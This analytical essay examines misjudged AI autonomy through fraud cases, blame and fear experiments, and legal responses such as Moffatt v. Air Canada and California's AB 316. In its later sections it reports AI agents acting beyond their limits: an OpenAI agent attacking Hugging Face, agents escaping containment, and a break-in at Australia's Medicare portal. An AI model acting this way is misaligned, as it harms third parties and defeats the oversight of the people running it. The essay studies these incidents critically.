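Saniger said in his pitch that bots crash whenever a shop changes its design. Prosecutors say he had bots built anyway in late 2021 and used them alongside the workers. Bots and workers together could pass either trial separately, so an investor would need to combine the trials by sending the thousand orders to the redesigned page, from addresses the company didn't recognise. Nate had also told an investor that an average order took 10 seconds. The SEC says manual orders took substantially longer, so timing the orders might have raised doubts.

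### Newer cases, mostly about other lies

Several later cases involve investment software that supposedly traded by itself. Bloomberg Government's *Vegas Firm's Options Trading Bots Didn't Really Exist, SEC Says* (2025) reports a suit against 5 Fruits Enterprises, which raised $4.7 million from over 140 investors. The SEC says the firm had no automated trading technology. In May 2026, the SEC (2026) charged a Texas man, Nathan Fuller, who allegedly raised about $12.3 million after promising, among other things, to use his own AI trading bots.

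In other cases, AI attracted the investors but the alleged lies were about customers and finances. Debevoise's *DOJ Signals AI Prosecution Priorities with Charges Against AI Technology Company Executives* (2026) covers the indictment of executives at iLearningEngines, which sold AI-driven business automation. Prosecutors said the company's customers and revenues were fake. The SEC's *GenesisAI Corp. and Archil Cheishvili* (2026) announces a settled case from August over a start-up that had planned a marketplace for AI models and raised more than $5.3 million from over 4,000 people. The complaint concerns its revenue forecasts, valuation and claimed customer waiting list. Including these two cases in a count of "AI fraud" would inflate an estimate of how often companies fake autonomy.

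The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has brought marketing cases that are just as mixed. In *Prepared Remarks for Venable Advertising Law Symposium*, Mufarrige (2026), the FTC's consumer protection director, described a suit against Air AI, which advertised "conversational AI" that could replace human customer service staff. He said buyers didn't earn the promised profits or even recover what they had paid. He also described the case of Workado, which claimed that its software could detect AI-written text with 98.3% accuracy. In internal tests on non-academic writing, it was right 53.2% of the time. Workado's figure has nothing to do with autonomy, but it is another example of how much a percentage can depend on what the company chose to measure.

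*The FTC Has Policed 13 AI Cases. None Target Agent Behavior* (Nair, 2026) lists as its most recent settlement a $930,000 agreement between the FTC and CMG Media in May 2026 over a fictitious "Active Listening" tool. The site labels its bylined writers "minds", so software may have written the article, and the count of 13 cases needs checking against the FTC's records.

More cases about what investors are told may follow. In a 30 October interview, reported in EconoTimes' *SEC Enforcement Chief Says AI Disclosures Could Trigger Action* (2026), SEC enforcement chief David Woodcock said the agency was examining what AI companies tell investors. He didn't name any companies.

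### Builder.ai and the 700 engineers

Cases like Presto and Nate don't mean that every AI company with a large overseas workforce is hiding people behind its product. Builder.ai is a counterexample. The London start-up sold custom apps, which customers planned with an AI assistant called Natasha, and it had raised more than $400 million from investors including Microsoft. When it collapsed in May 2025, posts and headlines around the world claimed that Natasha had really been 700 engineers in India pretending to be an AI.

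Gergely Orosz, who writes the software newsletter *The Pragmatic Engineer*, interviewed former employees and reported in June 2025 that this was false. Builder.ai did use hundreds of developers, but they built the customers' apps. A separate, much smaller team worked on Natasha and on a code generator, using commercial language models. The story was also implausible, since people can't write code fast enough to imitate a language model that answers in seconds.

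Former employees have some interest in defending their work, but their account explains the 700 engineers at least as well as the viral story does. An agency that builds apps would need developers whether or not its AI worked, so the number of engineers is very weak evidence of who was answering customers in the chat window.

The viral story was easy to believe partly because of an earlier one. In 2019 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Builder.ai, then called Engineer.ai, had exaggerated how much of its app-building was automated and relied heavily on human engineers. Even if that report was right, it doesn't show that anyone impersonated a chatbot six years later. The more damaging problem in 2025 seems to have been the company's accounts. Press reports said that its actual sales for 2024 were about a quarter of the $220 million it had told lenders to expect. An investor who remembers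 only the 700 engineers will learn to look for hidden workers but may not think to check the revenue.

### Checking, advising and driving

Amazon's Just Walk Out shops have no checkout. Cameras and shelf sensors record what customers take, and the system charges them after they leave. In April 2024 the technology news site *The Information* reported that more than 1,000 people in India worked on the system, and that in 2022 about 700 of every 1,000 sales needed human review. Many people retold this as workers in India watching shoppers live and acting as remote cashiers.

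Amazon disputed this, saying that the reviewers mainly labelled images to train the software and checked a small minority of visits when the software couldn't determine a purchase with confidence. It hasn't published the records that would show what share of visits they checked.

*The Information*'s figure of 700 is a count of reviews and doesn't show what the reviewers did, so even if it is accurate, it isn't evidence that people ran the shops. Reviewers might have changed only 20 of the 700 receipts, which would mean the software got the other 680 right, or they might have worked out what to charge for most of them because the software left them blank. They might also have been labelling old videos to improve next year's system, which has no effect on the customer's bill. The figure therefore supports the claim that the system needed a lot of human labour much better than the claim that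 it was fake.

With driverless cars, the distinction is whether remote staff advise the car or drive it. Waymo, which runs robotaxis in several American cities, explained its remote assistance in a 2024 blog post. When a car encounters something confusing, such as an odd arrangement of traffic cones, it can send a question and its camera views to a person. The person can point out that a lane is closed, ask the car to use a particular lane or, in the hardest cases, propose a path. Waymo says the car's software remains in control and can reject the advice.

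In February 2026 Waymo's safety chief, Mauricio Peña, told a US Senate hearing that some of these helpers worked in the Philippines, and many people took this to mean that the cars had foreign drivers. That month the company told Senator Ed Markey that about 70 helpers were on duty at any time for some 3,000 cars. That is one helper for every 43 cars, too few to drive them unless nearly all were parked. Outsiders have to trust the company's count, as with every figure in this section, though lying to a senator about it would be risky.

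By the four questions about control, the passenger sets the destination and a helper who proposes a path sometimes has a part in choosing the means, but the software still chooses the steering and braking from moment to moment. An engineer could test whether the software is driving by cutting the remote connection. A car with a remote driver would lose its driver at once, whereas an advised car should carry on along a clear road and wait only where it needs an answer. "A human was involved" is a poor summary because it is true of both Waymo's helper and Presto's worker, even though Presto's first version couldn't complete any order without the worker.

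### Whether watching is enough

An investor might hope to spot a hidden human operator by watching an agent closely. Francesca Ciardo, Davide De Tommaso and Agnieszka Wykowska tested whether people could do this with a robot in *Human-like Behavioral Variability Blurs the Distinction Between a Human and a Machine in a Nonverbal Turing Test* (2022). One participant in each pair sat beside iCub, a child-sized humanoid robot, and took turns with it pressing buttons in response to signals on a screen. Sometimes a program controlled when the robot pressed its button, and sometimes the other participant did so from another room. The person beside the robot had to judge which it was.

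The program varied its reaction times within the normal human range, although the pattern of fast and slow responses wasn't quite human. Participants did better than chance at recognising when a person was in control, but could not reliably tell when the program was.

A verdict of "human" would therefore be weak evidence that a person was in control. For example, if observers said "human" in 60% of cases controlled by a person and 50% of cases controlled by a program (invented figures that fit the pattern), and the two kinds of case were equally common, only about 55% of "human" verdicts would be right.

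An investor watching a shopping app has more to go on than an observer judging button presses. But Ciardo and colleagues, who weren't trying to sell anything, told participants that a person might be in control and didn't coach that person to respond like a machine. Someone at a staged demonstration may not suspect a hidden worker. The experiment also tested the reverse of the usual fraud, since its program imitated human timing, whereas Nate's workers allegedly stood in for software. It is best read as a warning that natural-looking behaviour doesn't settle whether a person or a program is in control, and that an investor should change the conditions instead of watching for longer.

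### Tokens that sell a story

Some investors pay for a story about an independent machine, even when there is no product. In 2024 Andy Ayrey, an artist and researcher in New Zealand, gave a language model called Truth Terminal an account on X, where it posted about an obscene internet meme as if it were a religion. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen sent it $50,000 in bitcoin. In October somebody else created a cryptocurrency token, GOAT, based on the meme, and Truth Terminal promoted it. By November GOAT's total market value was more than $1 billion.

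People soon called Truth Terminal the first AI millionaire, though it hadn't created the token, and the people who bought the token supplied the billion dollars. Ayrey had trained the model on material he selected and, by his own account, screened its posts. But the model wrote the strange text that made the account famous, so Ayrey's role was closer to an editor's than a ghostwriter's.

Li linked the rise in the Moltbook token's price to the idea that the machines were sentient, but we can't tell from the price alone what buyers believed. The price rose faster after Andreessen followed Moltbook's account on X, and a trader who thought people were controlling the agents could still have bought the token hoping to sell it to someone more impressed. Neither token gave its holders a share of the agents' earnings, so no income tied its price to what the agents could do.

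Researchers have measured this kind of effect more carefully for company names. In *A Rose.com by Any Other Name* (2001), Michael Cooper, Orlin Dimitrov and Raghavendra Rau studied companies that adopted internet-related names in 1998 and 1999. Over the ten days around the announcement of the new name, the companies' shares rose about 74% more than expected, and the gain was similar whether or not the company did much business online. There seems to be no comparable result for AI agents. To get one, researchers would have to compare how share prices respond when a company launches a working agent and when it only renames a chatbot, and they would need a reliable way to tell the two apart.

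## How perceived autonomy changes blame and fear

After an accident, misjudging an AI system's autonomy can change whom people blame and how much they fear the next system. Psychologists study these reactions by giving people invented stories and varying which decisions the AI makes. Because the stories include this information, the experiments show how people react once they believe a system is autonomous, but not whether they can recognise autonomy when they meet it.

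### Five experiments about one bank

Carro and Lagnado ran five experiments based on their scale of AI agency, which depends on who sets the goal and who chooses the means. About 690 people in the UK and the US each read one version of a story online. In most versions, a widely used AI system hacks hundreds of accounts at the fictional Zonda National Bank, which costs the bank and its clients millions of dollars. Before the hack, a user named Henry Brown talks to the AI.

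Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much each party caused the losses, how much it was to blame and how well it could have foreseen the losses. They also judged how likely the losses would have been without that party. They rated each party separately, so the ratings for one story can add up to far more than 100. The table shows the average ratings for causing the losses.

| Study | What happens in the story | Henry | AI | Developer |
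|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Henry asks for money; the AI chooses hacking | 42.2 | 80.4 | – |
| 2 | Henry orders the hacking | 82.0 | 62.2 | – |
| 2 | Henry asks for money; the AI chooses hacking | 50.9 | 79.5 | – |
| 2 | The AI sets its own goal and chooses hacking | 48.0 | 78.1 | – |
| 3 | The AI orders the hacking; Henry does it | 84.4 | 56.3 | – |
| 3 | The AI tells Henry to make money; he chooses hacking | 92.7 | 27.4 | – |
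| 4 | Henry orders the hacking; the developer had ignored a warning | 85.7 | 54.3 | 77.9 |
| 4 | Henry asks for money; the developer had skimped on testing | 38.1 | 73.3 | 81.8 |
| 5 | Henry orders the hacking; the AI has two parts | 88.7 | Model 51.8, tool 56.7 | – |
| 5 | Henry asks for money; the AI has two parts | 25.0 | Model 68.7, tool 78.4 | – |

In the first study, Henry asks an AI to "generate money quickly" and it decides by itself to rob a bank. The 50 participants rated the AI as a greater cause than Henry and blamed it more, by 78.4 to 45. Intent or foreseeability came up in 26% of their explanations, autonomy in 20%, and a broken rule or norm in 18%.

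The second study, with about 160 people, varied the AI's agency. In both versions, Henry asked for the money and the AI broke into the bank. When Henry also ordered the hacking, his rating rose from 50.9 to 82 and the AI's fell from 79.5 to 62.2. Blame shifted even more, to 86.7 for Henry and 47.4 for the AI. Someone who saw only the emptied accounts couldn't tell which version had happened, but a wrong guess about who chose the crime would change Henry's rating by about 31 points. The Hugging Face attack was roughly like the version in which a person sets the goal and the AI chooses the means.

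Carro and Lagnado contrast this result with an earlier experiment by Cheung and colleagues, in which one person instructed another to do something harmful. Participants generally picked the person who carried out the act as its cause. An AI that follows orders may seem less free to refuse than a human accomplice, which would explain why participants chose Henry instead. That is plausible, but Carro and Lagnado didn't measure how much control participants thought each party had.

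The versions also differ in Henry's intent, not only in who chose the means. When Henry orders the hacking, he intends a crime, and the story calls him "a malicious user". His higher rating therefore reflects some mixture of control and guilt. Another version could separate the two by having Henry pick a method that he reasonably thinks is harmless, or by having him set a criminal goal and leave the method to the AI.

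Who had set the goal hardly affected participants' ratings. In the version with the most AI agency, Henry only mentions that he wants funds for a political campaign. The AI infers that money would increase its own influence, and hacks the bank. Participants rated it at 78.1, no higher than the AI that Henry had asked for money. They gave Henry 48, although he had asked for nothing. The groups had only a little over 50 people each, so given the spread of answers, the true increase in the AI's rating could be as large as about 8 points. Even that would be less than half of the 17-point difference between an AI that was ordered to hack and one that chose to hack on its own. Perhaps once people know that an AI chose to commit a crime, its reason for wanting the money matters little to them.

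### The same choice by a person

The third study swapped the roles, so the AI told Henry to make money and he decided to hack the bank. Participants rated Henry 92.7 as a cause and 93.9 for blame, compared with 79.5 and about 74 for an AI that made the same decision in the second study. They also rated Henry higher than the AI for giving the harmless instruction, at 50.9 compared with 27.4. Participants therefore held a person more responsible than a machine in either role.

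When the instruction spelled out the crime, participants rated Henry above 80 as a cause and the AI around 60, whichever of them gave the order. They rated Henry as the greater cause even though the story in which the AI gives the order describes it as a "rogue AI system".

Carro and Lagnado cite other studies with different results. In studies of self-driving vehicles, people blamed the human less than the system, and in a healthcare study they judged the two about equally. The harsher judgment of Henry may be specific to deliberate crimes, where people expect a human to know better.

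### A developer who didn't test enough

The fourth study added the company that built the AI. In one version, the company had found in testing that the system could suggest attacks on banks, and released it anyway to beat competitors. In the other, the company hadn't done enough security testing, and Henry had asked for money and gone grocery shopping. The paper's results paragraph for this study mistakenly repeats the fifth study's, but the appendix gives the right figures.

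Participants rated the developer's blame at around 80 in both versions. When Henry had asked only for money, they blamed the developer most (82.2), followed by the AI (68.5) and Henry (36.4), even though the AI had chosen and carried out the hacking.

The causal rating of the user, Henry, fell from 50.9 in the second study to 38.1 when the developer was added, which was statistically significant (*p* = .040). The AI's fell from 79.5 to 73.3, which wasn't. Carro and Lagnado conclude that adding the developer took responsibility from the user but not from the AI. However, when they tested whether Henry's rating had fallen more than the AI's, they found no significant difference, so the results don't establish that the developer's presence affected the two differently.

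The choice of baseline also matters, because different people took part in each study. The second study's stories all included a line about Henry's political campaign, which the first and fourth studies left out. Henry's rating was 42.2 in the first study and only 4 points lower in the fourth, a difference that could easily be chance. But his shopping trip gave participants a new reason to blame him, which may have hidden part of a real fall. The evidence for the developer's high rating is much stronger than the evidence that it lowered Henry's.

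### Describing the AI in two parts

The fifth study changed only how the story described the machine. Participants read that an AI agent typically consists of a language model, which interprets the request and works out the steps, and an "agentic tool", which carries them out. This roughly matches the division between a model and its scaffold. The description could apply to any AI agent and adds no information about who set the goal, chose the crime or could have stopped it.

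Yet when Henry had asked only for money, his causal rating was 25.0, about half of the 50.9 he got when the story treated the AI as one thing. His blame rating fell from 49.7 to 28.2. This version of the story also lacks the campaign line, but his causal rating is still 17 points below the 42.2 in the first study, a difference that is unlikely to be chance.

Carro and Lagnado also report that the AI's rating fell from 79.5 to 68.7. However, 68.7 is the rating for the language model alone, and the tool was rated 78.4, almost as high as the whole system had been. Their appendix describes averaging the two parts, which would give about 73.5, a fall of 6 points instead of 11. Describing the AI as two parts seems to have lowered the user's rating much more than the AI's.

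They suggest that participants spread responsibility over more parties, which left less for Henry. But the version where he ordered the hacking had just as many parties, and his rating there stayed high, at 88.7. A longer account of the machine's steps may instead have made a brief, vague request seem remote from the result. Either way, a company could make its customers look less responsible for an accident by explaining its product's architecture, even if the explanation revealed nothing new about who decided what.

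Participants also rated the tool as more of a cause than the language model, although the model had directed it to hack the accounts. In a real agent such as the shop's, the scaffold mostly carries out what the model's output requests, so this judgment would treat the part that decided least as the main cause. The story encouraged this judgment by saying that the tool acted "autonomously".

### Tool or artist?

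Describing an AI system as acting on its own can shift credit as well as blame. In October 2018 the auction house Christie's sold *Edmond de Belamy*, a portrait generated by a machine-learning algorithm, for $432,500. Obvious, the Paris art collective that had selected, printed and marketed the image, told reporters that "an artificial intelligence managed to create art". Obvious received all the money, and none went to Robbie Barrat, a 19-year-old artist and programmer whose published code the collective seems to have adapted.

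Epstein, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?*, tested the effects of this kind of language. About 320 people read about an AI artwork that had either sold at a prestigious auction or broken copyright law. Some read a version that described the AI as a tool used by a human artist, while the others read one that described it as an artist itself.

Participants who read about an AI artist assigned more responsibility to the AI and to the technologist who had created the learning algorithm, and less to the human artist. The reported test results correspond to shifts of roughly 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations. When participants divided awards or fines totaling up to $400,000 among the people involved, the shifts were larger, about 0.6 for the artist and 0.5 for the technologist.

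In this study, human-like language mostly moved responsibility from the person who used the system to the person who built it, though participants still ranked the artist first in both versions. Some critics of such language had expected it to reduce everyone's responsibility. Calling the AI an artist may have helped Obvious sell the portrait, but it would also have strengthened Barrat's claim to some of the money.

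The two stories differed in both wording and behaviour. One described a person manipulating the AI, and the other described an AI taking independent actions. Epstein and colleagues acknowledge that they can't say whether the wording or the behaviour made the difference. If it was the behaviour, participants may have been responding sensibly to a difference in how much control the person and the AI each had. Hou and colleagues found that human-like descriptions barely changed people's views of AI, if at all, which is some reason to suspect that the behaviour accounted for much of the effect.

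*Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots* describes an experiment by Kim and Hinds in which people gave a robot more of the blame or credit for a task when it behaved autonomously, even if that behaviour hadn't directly contributed to the outcome.

### Tony plays the guitar

An AI agent's name and hobby are poor evidence of who controls it, but they can still affect how much people blame it. *It's the AI's fault, not mine* (Joo, 2024) reports three studies based on real failures, such as photo software that labelled Black people as gorillas and an algorithm that prioritized the wrong staff for vaccines.

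In the first study, 180 people divided 100% of the responsibility among the AI, its programmer, the company and the government. On average, the AI got about 8%, the programmer 40% and the company 35%. Participants who saw more of a mind in the AI gave it a larger share and the company a smaller one. This was a correlation, so Joo then varied the descriptions.

In the second study, some participants read that the AI was a tall man of 30 who liked hiking, coffee and *Star Wars*. They rated the AI's fault at 3.03 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 2.36 among people who read a plain description. They didn't blame anyone else less, and their ratings for the programmer and the company were also slightly higher, though not significantly.

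In Joo's third study, participants again divided 100% of the blame among several parties, this time for an AI that had been showing violent videos to small children. One version called the AI Tony and described it as "a fun-loving guy" who plays the guitar and can make intentional decisions, while the other left it unnamed. Participants assigned 10.2% of the blame to Tony and 5.8% to the unnamed system. The company's share was 23.2% in the Tony version and 29.5% in the other.

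Joo cautiously treats the company's smaller share of blame as a sign that people may use AI as a scapegoat. But if the shares must add up to 100%, a larger share for the AI means a smaller one for someone else. When participants could blame each party freely, they didn't blame the company less. The third study had only 101 people, and both differences are significant only on a one-tailed test, which looks for a change in one direction. On the more usual two-tailed test, each would have a *p*-value of about .09. The evidence that a perceived mind raises blame on the AI is fairly good, because the effect appears in all three studies, but the evidence that it reduces blame on the company is weak.

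Tony's 10% is also far below the share for the bank-robbing AI that chose hacking, which is about 37% if we convert the blame ratings from Carro and Lagnado's fourth study into shares. The conversion is rough, because people might answer differently if they had to divide a fixed total. The stories also differ, since the bank-robbing AI weighs its options and chooses a crime, while in Joo's third story the algorithm and a management team make the final decisions together. People seem to blame an AI much more for a decision it made alone than for having a personality.

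### The nearest human

People can also blame a person too much for what a machine did. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes cases in which someone with limited control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails. The name comes from the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. In these cases, blaming the human operator protects the technology's reputation.

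One of Elish's main cases is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water in the steam generator tank, so the operators judged it from another tank. That tank stayed full, so they thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the uranium core melted.

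Less than two weeks later, a *Los Angeles Times* headline blamed the accident "primarily on human error". An Associated Press report on the official findings also led with the operators, and mentioned only at the end that the plant's design made it hard to control. The plant's managers had known for weeks about problems with the clogged pipe that set off the accident, but had kept the reactor running.

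Elish objects that people treated the operators' decision to switch off the pumps as the whole explanation, but doesn't claim the operators were blameless. Elish sees the same danger for the safety driver in the self-driving Uber that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The driver's job was to watch the car's systems and take over in an emergency, and she faced possible criminal charges when Elish wrote.

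An agent that asks for approval can put its owner in a similar position. Suppose the shop's agent asks the owner to approve an £80 refund, but its summary leaves out that the customer has already had one. She taps "approve". The log now records her decision, and her accountant will probably blame her for the loss, although she saw only the facts that the agent had included.

In the fourth bank study, Henry also looks like a candidate for a moral crumple zone. He had left the AI unsupervised, and the developer said that users were supposed to watch it. Participants still blamed the developer more than twice as much as Henry. This may be because they read about the developer's failure as an established fact, while newspaper readers in 1979 heard about the operators first. Elish's cases illustrate how blame can settle on the nearest person, but not how often it does. An experiment could test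 the effect of timing by telling participants about the supervisor's mistake immediately and the developer's a week later.

### An assistant that turns itself on

Fear is harder to study this way than blame, because it often concerns AI in general rather than one incident. In *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 2,702 US adults to separate autonomy, the capacity to govern oneself, from sentience, the capacity to sense and feel. Stories about AI often combine the two.

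Participants read about Corion, an imaginary office assistant that does calculations and looks things up. The autonomous Corion can turn itself on at any time. When a cool breeze enters the room, it turns itself on, abandons its calculations and decides to read about wind and heat. The non-autonomous Corion stays off until someone needs a calculation. The sentient Corion feels intense pleasure at the breeze, while the non-sentient one feels nothing. All participants then read that Corion's boss had blamed it for a mistake and made it work overtime.

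Perceived threat was the average of three answers about whether AI may harm people, including future generations. Other questions measured support for bans on advanced AI. The table gives effects as *d*, the difference between groups in standard deviations, or as η<sub>p</sub>², roughly the share of the variation in answers that the description accounts for.

| Experiment | People | Effect of autonomy on threat | Effect of sentience on threat | Support for bans |
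|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 254 | *d* = 0.28 | Not tested | No clear effect of autonomy |
| 2 | 256 | Not tested | *d* = 0.32 | Higher with sentience |
| 3 | 741 | η<sub>p</sub>² = .01 | No clear effect | Lower with sentience; no clear effect of autonomy |
| 4 | 1,451 | η<sub>p</sub>² = .003 | No clear effect | No clear effect of either |

Autonomy raised perceived threat in all three experiments that varied it, but the effects were small, and smaller in the later experiments. The later two effects were about 0.24 and 0.11 when converted to *d*, the scale used for the first. With a *d* of 0.11, a randomly chosen person who had read about an autonomous Corion would feel more threatened than a randomly chosen person who hadn't about 53% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

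Pauketat and colleagues conclude that autonomy is more threatening than sentience. Sentience alone had as large an effect in the second experiment as autonomy had in the first, but participants in the second also assumed that a sentient Corion was much more autonomous (*d* = 1.64). When later stories specified both qualities, sentience no longer had a clear effect on threat. People may therefore fear a sentient machine partly because they expect it to act on its own. The largest experiment only weakly supports the conclusion that autonomy is more threatening, since the effect of autonomy was barely significant there (*p* = .043).

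Two things make the lack of any effect on support for bans less surprising. First, although people who felt more threatened tended to favour bans, with correlations of about 0.5, the effect on support may have been too small to detect. If autonomy affected support only by making people feel threatened, a shift of 0.11 in threat would change support by only about 0.06, which is too small to detect reliably even with 1,451 people. Second, the questions didn't match the story well. One asked about a global ban on developing "AI-enhanced humans", and another concerned sentient AI. Someone nervous about software that turns itself on may have no view on either.

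An older experiment did find that people were more opposed to robotics research after watching robots described as autonomous. Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck (2017), in *Can we control it?*, showed Americans a video of robots performing various tasks. They told some participants that the robots were autonomous and could disregard human commands, and others that the robots could only follow commands. The first group also saw robots in general as a greater threat to jobs, resources and safety, and to what makes humans distinctive.

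The different kinds of autonomy could explain why the two sets of results differ. Corion's autonomy consists mostly of starting its own runs and changing its own goals, and nothing it does is dangerous. The robots in the video could ignore an order, which raises the question of who could stop them. Złotowski and colleagues also asked about research on robots, which participants had just watched. An agent with a heartbeat timer is more like Corion than those robots, because its owner can still switch it off. If people hear "autonomous" and imagine a machine that refuses orders, they will probably fear an ordinary agent more than its control structure justifies.

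### Why polls can't isolate the effect

Many Americans are worried about AI. In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026 (*Most adults think AI is developing too fast*), 64% of US adults said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (Our World in Data, November 2026) compares five surveys, including a September Quinnipiac poll in which 73% of respondents were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

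These answers don't show what people believe about who controls AI systems. Two respondents could both be very concerned for different reasons. One might think that Moltbook's agents invented a religion with no human help, which credits them with more autonomy than the evidence supports. The other might have read about the attack on Hugging Face and know that agents chose the target themselves. The poll would count both answers the same way.

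Many worries don't depend on autonomy. A person may fear losing a job to software that does exactly what an employer tells it, or fear criminals who use an obedient model. Ability can be frightening by itself. Livingstone, Bartneck and colleagues found that people saw robots as more threatening after watching a video of an android that could supposedly outperform humans. Concern was widespread before most people had heard of AI agents. Pauketat and colleagues cite a 2021 survey in which 69% of US adults thought AI might harm people in the country. By 2023, 48% agreed that it was a likely cause of human extinction.

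A rise in concern over time wouldn't answer the question either, because models have become more capable while news about agents has spread. The Corion experiments can't answer it because they compare a fully autonomous assistant with one that can't turn itself on, and both descriptions are true within the story. The experiments therefore measure how people react to autonomy, not how they react when they are mistaken about it.

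A better survey would describe a real incident, ask respondents who they think chose each step, and then give a random half of them the known facts about who was in control. The difference in concern between the two halves would show how much mistaken beliefs had mattered. The facts could easily make some respondents more worried, such as those who had assumed that a person picked Hugging Face as the target and then learned that nobody did.

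## What misjudged autonomy does to law and policy

Members of Congress responded to the Hugging Face attack within two days of OpenAI's announcement. On 23 July, Reuters (2026) reported that an OpenAI system had "gone rogue" and that lawmakers were proposing an AI Kill Switch Act, which would let federal authorities halt AI models. Representative Ted Lieu said in a statement that "powerful AI systems can go rogue" (Quartz, 2026).

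A kill switch changes who can stop an agent, but OpenAI could already stop its own agents. OpenAI didn't know about the attack until afterward, and federal officials would have found out even later. The bill could help if a company refused to shut a model down, but OpenAI didn't refuse to do that in July.

### The machine's character and the company's tests

Critics of the word "rogue" fear that overstating an AI agent's autonomy turns policy debate towards the machine's character and away from permissions and testing. The use of such language is well documented, but claims about its effect on policy rest mostly on argument. On the day of the kill switch proposal, six House members from both parties proposed independent security audits for the most powerful models, according to Reuters. A Senate hearing on 30 September had "Rogue AI" in its title, but *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained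 AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) describes a discussion largely about company liability, testing and monitoring. *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (Roll Call, 2026) reports that the chairman, Josh Hawley, used the hearing to promote a planned bill that would make technology firms liable for their agents' attacks.

Other groups avoided the word from the start. In July the consumer group Public Citizen told Congress in its *Congressional Open Letter* (2026) that the incident "arose from decisions OpenAI made". In August the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI, 2026) co-hosted an event on "containment failures" at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute. That phrase directs attention to the sandbox, which engineers can repair. But it could make people underestimate the agents' contribution, since a sandbox too weak to hold an agent may hold a simple script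 for years.

Overestimating an AI's autonomy could also shift responsibility from companies to software, though the measured evidence for this is mixed. In the bank experiments, participants blamed the AI heavily when it chose the crime, but they blamed a careless developer even more. The participants were also members of the public rating invented stories, not judges or legislators. In the best-documented case, an airline argued that its software was responsible and lost.

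### Air Canada's chatbot

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and he asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the discount within 90 days. Another page on the site said the airline didn't give this discount after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay it. Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims.

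In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), tribunal member Christopher Rivers wrote that the airline was in effect suggesting the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", which he called "a remarkable submission". The "separate legal entity" wording is Rivers's summary of the airline's position, though people often quote it as Air Canada's own. He held that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. Air Canada had to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

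Under the decision, it didn't matter whether the chatbot had composed its answer or retrieved it from a list. Moffatt still had to prove negligent misrepresentation, which a screenshot of the conversation helped him do. He had to show that the airline owed him a duty of care, that the statement was untrue, that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make it accurate, and that he had reasonably relied on it and lost money.

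The tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts. The chatbot also only gave information. If an agent books a flight that nobody requested, there may be no statement for anyone to rely on, so a claimant would need a different legal theory. The case still shows that calling the chatbot independent didn't protect the company that ran it.

### When an incident looks like a bug

Underestimating an agent's autonomy can also distort policy, because an organisation that treats the agent's choice as an ordinary malfunction may fix the wrong thing. Amazon blamed its outage on "user error", but if Kiro had chosen a destructive command that no engineer requested, retraining the engineer wouldn't stop it from making the same choice with the next user. This effect on safety has been argued but not shown, since we can't tell from the words "user error" what Amazon changed.

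The evidence that OpenAI neglected containment is stronger. On 27 June, about two weeks before the attack, its on-call team saw no need to stop a run whose agents were using an improvised message board. This was a documented missed opportunity, but the team may not have misjudged the agents' autonomy. It could have understood that the agents had improvised the message board and thought it harmless.

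*Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026) reported that in June an OpenAI agent had broken into a data portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI didn't tell the government until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", and by November his government was planning tighter rules.

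That response judged the seriousness of the breach separately from the damage, and it didn't depend on knowing the agent's motive. A breach that does no damage still shows that a safeguard failed. The three-month delay doesn't prove that OpenAI had dismissed the breach as a bug, because the company may not have recognised it until it went back through old records. That would be a failure of monitoring.

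A third danger is that people who have seen one exaggerated story exposed will dismiss the next true one. Someone who learned in February that marketers were behind famous Moltbook screenshots had some reason to doubt the July reports of the Hugging Face attack. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* quotes Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, who wrote that readers would have rejected the attack as fiction for being "too on the nose".

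No one seems to have studied this effect for AI agents, but there is similar research on tornado warnings. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared American areas with different rates of false alarms and found that a one-standard-deviation rise in the false-alarm ratio was associated with 12 to 29% more expected deaths. Tornado warnings come repeatedly from one official source, so people can learn how reliable it is. Stories about agents come from companies, journalists and anonymous accounts, so a reader might lose trust only in the source that was wrong. The tornado result makes the worry plausible for AI, but we can't use it to estimate how large the effect would be.

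### What AB 316 rules out

California has written part of the answer in *Moffatt* into law. Under Assembly Bill 316, which took effect in January 2026, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed someone may not argue in their defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff".

Suppose the shop's overnight agent sends its reply to a mailing list of 400 strangers, and the message reveals a customer's address. If the customer sues in California, the owner can no longer avoid liability just by showing that she was asleep and the model picked the list. The customer must still prove the rest of the claim, such as that the owner failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the harm.

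The law also lets defendants present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. The owner could argue that nobody in her position would have expected an agent with a £50 refund limit to find a mailing list. She could also blame the developer for a poor warning. These arguments may depend on the same transcript as the banned argument. A lawyer could easily present "the agent did it by itself" as evidence for a different claim, that nobody could have foreseen it. Courts will have to decide how to separate the banned argument from the permitted ones.

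### "Varying levels of autonomy"

The EU AI Act uses autonomy to define what it regulates, not to assign blame. It defines an AI system as a machine-based system that is designed to operate with "varying levels of autonomy" and that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. An explanatory passage in the Act describes autonomy as some degree of independence from human involvement.

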